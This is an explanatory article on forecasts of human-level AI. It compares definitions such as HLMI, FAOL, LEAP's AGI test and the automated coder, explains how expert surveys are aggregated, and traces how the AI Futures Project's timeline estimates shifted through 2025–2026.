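# When human-level AI might arrive: forecasts, the shape of progress and the remaining bottlenecks

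## What counts as human-level AI, and what a forecast of it says

Human-level AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across most kinds of cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival run from 2027 to the next century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably exist in 2027. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 for AGI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and got 2047 for one milestone and 2116 for another that sounds almost the same. Part of the spread exists because these forecasts were not all about the same event.

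*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Readers can tell how much of this disagreement is real only if they know what each forecaster counts as human-level AI.

### The thresholds

AGI has no standard definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. "Most" is vague, so anyone who wants to score a forecast later needs a more precise definition.

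The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Its spring 2026 questions defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. The system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", measured against 2025 performance, "on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" in the job. It must also have "an inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor", where inference means running a finished model. A system that beats nine lawyers in ten at nearly all their desk work but costs ten times a lawyer's wages is therefore not AGI by this test. Nor is one that beats the lawyers cheaply but fails at a single other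 desk job. A footnote in the same publication gives a different definition, beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top human performance is a harder standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" is vaguer than "at least 90%". The two-part definition is safer to quote because it appears beside the results.

AI Impacts, the research project behind the 2023 survey, defines two terms. For Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both concern feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive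 before employers replace any workers. The machines can also be specialized, with one performing surgery and another preparing tax returns.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events ought to fall close together, and the gap between 2047 and 2116 is as much a puzzle about the respondents as about AI. Sarma and colleagues, in a text drafted by language models and revised by RAND researchers, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey question explicitly rules out that reading, but Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have read it that way too. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, also uses the abbreviation HLMI, there short for "human-level machine intelligence". It means that machines can collectively do *almost* all economically relevant tasks, which is a lower bar than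 every task.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines AGI by four conditions, which include robotic skills. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. According to the review, the definition is both too strict and too loose. A system could do most remote jobs and still fail to meet it, because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. A system could also meet all four conditions and be unable to do most remote jobs, because the conditions don't cover long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight.

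The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones about AI research. One is the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would rather lose its human engineers than write code without AI. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition, under which AI using 5% of the company's computing power, with no human coders, could code as fast as the human coders would without AI. The comparison is between AI alone and humans alone, so a company could pass this threshold and still keep its engineers, because the two together may do better than either.

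A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The exact definition used here requires the AI to qualify as an automated coder and to have enough "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. When running on 1% of the company's computing power, the AI must show taste as good as if every human researcher on the project were as skilled as the best one.

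When the group has to use the term AGI, it means what it calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its working test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

Some forecast dates are for events other than human-level AI. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, is about the automation of AI research and development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the median professional and the best.

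### A system that proves theorems and cannot run an office

Suppose an AI system can prove major theorems, as AI did in 2026, but neither it nor any other machine can run a small office for a month or fold a basket of laundry. Whether that system counts as human-level depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Does running the office matter? | Does the laundry matter? | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes | Yes | No |
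| FAOL | Yes | Yes | No |
| AGI (LEAP) | Yes | No | Almost certainly not |
| AGI (Metaculus) | No | Robotic skill does | Probably not |
| TED-AI | Yes, where the work is remote | No | Almost certainly not |
| Automated coder | No | No | Possibly |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No | No | Possibly |

Proving theorems does very little to qualify the system as HLMI. Grace and colleagues listed laundry and publishable theorems separately among 39 tasks, and their respondents expected machines to do the laundry within ten years and prove the theorems in 22. A machine that can prove such theorems may still be unable to do laundry, even though the experts thought laundry was easier.

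The LEAP definition has a loophole because it counts tasks and allows the system to fail one in ten. If a system answered mail, paid invoices and booked rooms better than a 90th-percentile office manager, but lost track of the work after a week, it might still meet a literal reading of the definition for that occupation. The result depends on whether keeping the office running counts as one task among many or as most of the job, which the definition leaves unclear.

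The two research milestones don't depend on the office work in the example, so the same system could meet both while failing at that work, if it also writes software and picks experiments well enough. A forecaster who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and one who expects HLMI in 2047 could therefore both be right. The dispute remains, though, because Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028.

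### What a forecast is

A careful forecast of AGI is a probability distribution over the possible years of arrival, with some probability left for "never". A single date is a summary of that distribution, and different summaries of the same distribution can be years apart.

| Period of arrival | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 9% |
| 2028 | 14% | 23% |
| 2029 | 10% | 33% |
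| 2030 | 8% | 41% |
| 2031 | 6% | 47% |
| 2032 | 5% | 52% |
| 2033–2035 | 11% | 63% |
| 2036–2040 | 12% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the point at which the running total reaches 50%, here 2032. This person can truthfully say both "2028 is the most likely year" and "my median is 2032". They also think it 77% likely that AGI will *not* have arrived by the end of 2028. The quartiles are the points at which the total reaches 25% and 75%, here 2029 and the end of 2040. Forecasters seldom report an average, since any probability on "never" makes it infinite.

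This lopsided shape is typical, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could be delayed indefinitely. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow over time, which lengthens the late tail. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder, since superseded, was similarly lopsided, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

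People confuse the mode of a forecast with its median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named their scenario *AI 2027* after the year they considered most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. When the group released new figures, several newspapers compared the old mode with the central output of its newer model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that this mixed two kinds of number. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so measuring from 2027 overstated the shift by a year.

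Surveys combine individual forecasts into a group median in different ways. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and averaged the curves. Their 2047 figure is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment. The LEAP figure of 2050, by contrast, is the median of the experts' own answers.

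Many forecasts are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but gave no such instruction for FAOL. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A forecaster might give a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 if nobody slows development down and 5% if somebody does, and think a slowdown 30% likely. Their overall chance for 2027 would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5%, or 43.5%. They would therefore think arrival in 2027 probable if there is no slowdown, but improbable overall.

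The LEAP dates apply only if more than half the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Given that condition, the median date is 2050 and the quartiles are 2039 and 2065. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and a straight line between the published points puts even odds at around 2057. This arithmetic is rough, because it combines medians from two questions the Institute asked separately, but the result is closer to what most people would take "the median forecast" to mean.

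A condition can also be the most informative part of a forecast, because it shows how much a particular event would change the forecasters' estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that, within the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two. The estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

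### How developers build and measure a model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through the model, which predicts each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Pretraining loss is the model's prediction error on text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

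*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists these two stages among four drivers of recent progress. The other two are test-time compute, or letting a trained model calculate for longer before it answers, and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a job in many steps.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication. Developers pay for training up front and for running the model each time someone uses it. The LEAP definition caps only the running cost.

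A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too near the top for the test to distinguish them. They also note that test questions leak into training data. METR's time horizon is harder to saturate. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR estimated an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on software tasks for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

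None of the thresholds above is a benchmark score, so a forecaster who extends a benchmark trend has to decide which score would count as an automated coder. Kokotajlo first chose an 80% time horizon of three years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that he cut this to one year because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite time horizon would correspond to the milestone. The shape of the trend matters just as much. METR found that one setting in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049 under the same definition.

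## What experts say when they are surveyed

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues ran the first, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The questions have hardly changed since, so the answers are easier to compare across years than with those from other organisations' surveys.

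The team writes to every author it can reach from leading publication venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. Most of these venues are conferences, because machine-learning researchers publish mostly there. The first two surveys drew on NeurIPS and ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences. The third drew on six venues and went out to about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the project was still updating in 2024, lists the response rates and HLMI dates in this table.

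| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Venues | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2 | 2061 | after 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 6 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 entry for full automation of labor (FAOL) is based on a remark by Grace and colleagues that all three surveys put FAOL more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

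The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider sample doesn't seem to be the reason, since Grace and colleagues found that adding venues made no notable difference to opinion. Forecasts for specific tasks barely changed. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date moved one year earlier, and for 11 of them the date moved later. Revised estimates for particular skills can therefore hardly account for the 13-year shift. Perhaps respondents had come to believe that the last steps would follow quickly once machines had managed the early ones.

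The latest survey in the AI Impacts series took place in 2024 and had 1,580 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, summarizes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 survey had about 1,200 more respondents. The 2024 respondents answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

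### Two similar questions with answers 69 years apart

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). It assigned people to the questions at random, so the gap between the two forecasts is unlikely to come from differences between the groups.

The survey also used two forms of the question. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until the chance of reaching the milestone was 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that the milestone would arrive by fixed years. Adamczewski published the unprocessed answers, and the median answers are below.

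| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked for a year gave even odds of HLMI within 20 years. Those asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance in that time and reached even odds at 40 years. After smoothing the answers, Grace and colleagues got 17 years from one form of the question and 34 from the other. They don't know which is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The familiar 2047 estimate therefore combines forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057, and which of these a respondent's answer is closer to depends on how the question is worded.

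The gap between tasks and occupations is larger, and it appears under both forms of the question. Grace and colleagues offer several possible causes but don't settle on any of them. One is that only the HLMI group had to assume no major disruption to science, but that cannot explain much by itself. Even if disruption would rule out full automation, respondents would have to give science only a one-in-fifteen chance of escaping major disruption to get from a 30% chance within 20 years down to 2%, and few AI researchers can be that pessimistic.

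The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the FAOL group gave a date for all jobs, they had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have led them to give later dates. The occupations they named were most often in computing and mathematics, their own field, with 91 mentions, compared with 77 for the physical, life and social sciences and 56 for healthcare. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind physical work that "task" does not, and some people may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. These explanations could all be partly true.

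Adamczewski mentions a more radical possibility, that expert opinion on the date is undefined or unstable. Respondents with a settled belief about when machines will outperform humans should give compatible answers to all these questions. The size of the gap suggests that many had no such belief and made up a number on the spot, which small cues can strongly influence.

### How thousands of answers become one date

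A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to these three points using the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%. Two numbers set the curve's shape, and a program picks the pair that minimizes the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three, so the fitted curve sometimes differs from the person's answers. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But the combined forecast hardly changed when he switched to more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

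The next step is to combine the curves, and here the choice of method does matter. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year, whereas Adamczewski takes the median. Three imaginary respondents are enough to show the difference:

| Milestone reached by | Anna | Ben | Carla | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 10% | 0% | 23% | 10% |
| 2055 | 98% | 50% | 3% | 50% | 50% |
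| 2075 | 100% | 80% | 10% | 63% | 80% |
| 2100 | 100% | 95% | 25% | 73% | 95% |

Both methods give a 50% chance by 2055. But Anna's forecast raises the mean in the early years and Carla's lowers it in the late ones, so the mean gives a much wider spread of dates. The same happens in the real data. The 2023 respondents' mean probability of FAOL reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2116 and 80% only in 2843, because a sizeable minority thought FAOL very unlikely even over centuries.

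Averaging the years themselves would be worse. The mean answer for the time until even odds of FAOL was about 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. If one person says 10% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric one about 1%. That method fails here because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the average regardless of the other responses.

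Adamczewski also merged the two questions into one forecast, weighting them equally. It gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He merged them partly because readers seldom see the later FAOL date. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date (2047), one also gave the FAOL date (2116), and the rest gave neither. A merged figure would prevent this selective quoting, but neither group gave 2073 as its date. If the two groups understood their questions differently, the merged figure does not forecast any specific event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement, and very low confidence in the switch to the median.

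He is surest that summaries should show how much respondents disagree, and he is right. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Respondents don't seem to know how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

### What the 2026 panel adds

The LEAP panel gave its AGI dates in its eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists at 80%. The experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

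The experts' median of 2050 assumes that the agreement happens. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves their overall median to roughly 2057. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), halfway between the published points for 50% (2050) and 75% (2065). The same method puts a 25% overall chance at about 2042, since the conditional chance is then 31% (0.25 / 0.8), about a quarter of the way from the 25% point (2039) to the 50% point (2050). The overall chance reaches 75% only after 2065, the latest date the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

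The question also depends on a vote by experts, who may argue for years after a system first meets the definition, so agreement will probably come somewhat later than AGI itself.

The Institute misreported the answers to a similar question in an earlier round. It had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", and the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that nobody had given a probability. The objection is sound, because a forecaster can be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute then changed the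 wording in its report. The 2026 AGI question does ask for a probability, but the event being forecast is still a majority opinion.

Like the AI Impacts respondents, the panelists disagree widely. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Better evidence might therefore narrow each expert's range considerably without resolving the disagreement between them.

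### Why some groups give dates in the early 2030s

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, polled attendees. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. Their median year was 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance. The middle half of the 50% dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045.

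This question had no condition attached, so it should be compared with the LEAP panel's 2057, a gap of about 24 years. Differences in definition explain only some of that gap. The summit's definition of AGI was stricter in that it included physical jobs. AGI had to be able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and one attendee would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The LEAP definition is stricter in other ways, since it covers *every* non-physical occupation and requires a product on the market.

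Selection could explain much more. One commenter on the survey noted that people who think AGI is a century away seldom make a career of preventing AI catastrophes. Another complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views and had given them memos by central figures in the same circle. An organiser accepted that the group leaned that way but thought the memos had little influence, partly because many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them.

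The 2023 AI Impacts data show that selection alone could produce such a result. Among respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, about 15% said within seven years, which means 2030 or sooner. A meeting of people with those views would have looked much like the summit, even if they had no better information than other researchers. The data can't show that selection did produce the result, because people may also have come to expect early AGI by working on AI safety and following the field closely.

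Other groups with an unusual interest in AI give similar dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a median best guess of 2032 among its respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a self-selected group, roughly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Both groups probably contain more people who take advanced AI seriously than a list of conference authors does.

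Selection seems to have mattered less in older surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled several groups in 2012 and 2013 and found a median of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Attendees at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) said 2040, while members of the Greek association for AI, who had no special interest in AGI, said 2050. That ten-year gap is less than half the present gap between enthusiasts and ordinary researchers.

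When employees of AI companies predict rapid progress, it is hard to tell how much their incentives influence them and how much their knowledge does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares survey responses from US adults and employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The staff stand to gain if customers and investors believe in rapid progress, and most of them presumably joined because they already believed in it. But they also see more of the technology. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Employees who have seen AI speed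 up their work this much have a reason to expect further progress, apart from any financial interest. However, their jobs may be unusually easy to speed up, in which case they would overestimate how soon AI will do the same for other jobs.

Expertise explains less of the variation in forecasts than one might expect. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Superforecasters have the forecasting skill but usually not the AI expertise, yet in LEAP their date was only three years from the experts'. People who know more about AI don't consistently give earlier dates, either. In a 2017 survey on the AI Impacts list, AI experts gave 2061 as the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, while non-experts gave 2039. In 2026, however, the people closest to the technology often give the earliest dates.

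### The argument over response rates

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. The results are biased if those who answered care more about advanced AI than their colleagues do, as critics have often said. Grace responds to them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates were lower for longer mailing lists, and about 10% would be expected for lists over 20,000. The 15% rate is respectable compared with that 10% and with the 4% response rate of another recent survey of AI researchers.

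A survey with a respectable response rate can still be biased, so Grace's other arguments against bias matter more. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered respondents about $50 each to attract people with no special interest in it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit in annoyance at the later questions about human extinction. Grace also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample.

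That last check is good evidence about risk, which is what most critics had in mind. It is weaker evidence about dates, since a researcher who finds the subject of human-level AI silly could have ignored even a vague invitation. The one measured bias that clearly affects dates has the opposite effect, making the forecast slightly later than a fully representative sample would have given. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond.

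Grace acknowledges that the experts' predictions change with how the questions are framed, and that they differ so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. Even a perfect response rate would not fix these problems. She treats the results as rough estimates and a reason for closer study.

### Surveys beside other methods

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues compares surveys with prediction markets and with models that extrapolate from computing power. Forecast dates have moved earlier under all of these methods, and the reviewers think this agreement makes the trend more credible. That is true only to the extent that the methods are independent, and they share influences. Researchers who answer surveys also read about the models and see the market prices, and forecasters of every kind saw the release of ChatGPT. The agreement is therefore better evidence about the direction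 of change than about any particular year, and the reviewers make a similar distinction. They estimate that the framing of a question alone shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

They also call the whole field immature, because too few forecasts have resolved to show which methods work and too few outsiders check the influential models. RAND wants forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. The AI Impacts surveys mostly meet that standard, but surveys of company staff do not. RAND also wants more conditional questions, such as how the date would change under a different level of investment, because a probability alone gives a government little idea of the effects of its own choices.

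Sarma and colleagues would prepare for an early date even if it is unlikely, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. They suggest agreeing in advance on which observations would require revising the assumptions behind the later dates, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

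## The case for arrival within a few years

People who expect human-level AI within a few years think that AI will soon pass tests like these. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI has become steadily more capable as developers have put in more compute, data and research.
2. Those inputs will keep growing for some years.
3. The abilities AI still lacks are like the ones it has recently gained.
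4. AI that automates AI research will shorten the rest of the way.

### What each premise contributes

If capability rises steadily with inputs, forecasters can estimate when human-level AI will arrive from how fast those inputs are growing and how much more of them it needs, without first having to explain intelligence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

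Continued growth in inputs makes the next few years the most likely time for human-level AI to arrive. In March 2025 Todd argued that his four drivers of progress, from pretraining to agent scaffolding, would all keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he found that they had so far. The case for early arrival doesn't require this growth to last forever. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that it will slow soon, as companies run short of chips, money, energy or people to hire. If it does slow, human-level AI that hasn't arrived by the early 2030s could take much longer.

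The claim that the remaining gaps will close relies on the record of earlier limitations being overcome. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that the last ten years had brought "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". But he took two current limitations seriously: AI models don't keep learning on the job as an employee does, and they need far more data than a person to learn the same thing. Patel (2026), who now expects an early date, agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that missing learning abilities make current models less productive. Progress on other limitations is weak evidence that these two will be overcome, because both have persisted through the same ten years.

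Kokotajlo answers that AI may not need either ability to automate AI research. Larger versions of current systems might be enough, and the automated researchers could then discover the missing methods. The argument therefore depends most on the fourth premise. If it holds, automated research could close a gap that isn't closing by itself, and progress could continue after growth in compute slows. Without it, the argument still supports fairly early dates, but only if the gaps close at the current pace.

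However, automating research may not lead to AI that can do everything else. Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that people who expect a later date usually dispute a different step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts in every field. That step may require data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect. He is right that METR's evidence doesn't bear on this step, so it gives people who already doubted the step no reason to change their minds.

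### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project has turned the argument into a computer model. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If better methods let a company reach the same capability with half the compute, its effective compute has doubled. The main inputs are the leading company's compute and research staff, and a forecast of how fast each will grow.

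The forecast originally set the requirement for an automated coder by extending METR's time horizon trend to the length of task such a system was expected to handle. A simplified calculation shows how the arrival date depends on that length. METR's 80% time horizon in May 2026 was about three hours. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, it is just over nine doublings away. It would arrive in mid-2029 at four months per doubling, or in August 2030 at five and a half months. If it needs three working years instead, the four-month pace would reach that around the start of 2030.

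In the full model, this line curves. Slower growth in compute pushes the date back, and research automation brings it forward. The authors also think each doubling may be easier than the last, since AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, at which point the horizon will be infinite. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching to a plain exponential, with his other settings unchanged, pushed his forecast for the automated coder back five years, to 2034.

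Research speeds up in the model in two ways. Automated coding lets a company build experiments faster, but this helps less as the company runs out of compute for them. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. New ideas also get harder to find, which counteracts both speedups.

Progress after full automation depends on whether each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the previous one, five doublings take under 17 months, and the total stays below 20 months however many follow. If each takes 20% longer, five take almost four years. With Lifland's settings in December, improvements in research taste alone made each doubling slower than the last in the median case, but doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. The full model also includes growth in compute, which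 makes progress somewhat faster than this.

The program runs many simulations, drawing the uncertain settings from ranges that each author chooses. The probability that a milestone arrives by a given year is the share of simulations in which it does. The authors acknowledge that only some of the settings rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The guesses include the time horizon an automated coder needs, whether doublings get easier, and how quickly AI's research taste improves.

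Each author then adjusts the model's result by hand. In December the model put Lifland's median for an automated coder in late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

### How the dates moved

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder, late 2029 | Automated coder, mid-2032 | A rebuilt model with less early research speed-up |
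| April 2026 | Automated coder, mid-2028 | Automated coder, mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April | New ways to set the requirement |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder, so the dates moved further between April and November than they appear to in the table.

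The December model gave dates three to five years later than the model the group had published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Most of the change came from better modelling, not new evidence. The largest part, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could replace all human coders. The old model had wrongly left out diminishing returns to research and also contained a bug. Kokotajlo thought progress would probably slow within a year or two, because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning at a rate they couldn't sustain.

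By April there was no sign of a slowdown. The AI Futures Project added results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and adopted METR's revised time horizon figures. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six months in the simplified calculation above.

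In August the dates barely moved, but Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers (1 means no speedup). Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that it needed to reach 20, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain would then rise from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

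The current uplift is uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder to May 2029, and one of 4 brings it forward to September 2027.

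Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the settings for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have subconsciously picked numbers to fit their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate forecasters would be. The authors also decided in August that their dates would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. They hadn't been clear about this before, so the earlier dates aren't strictly comparable.

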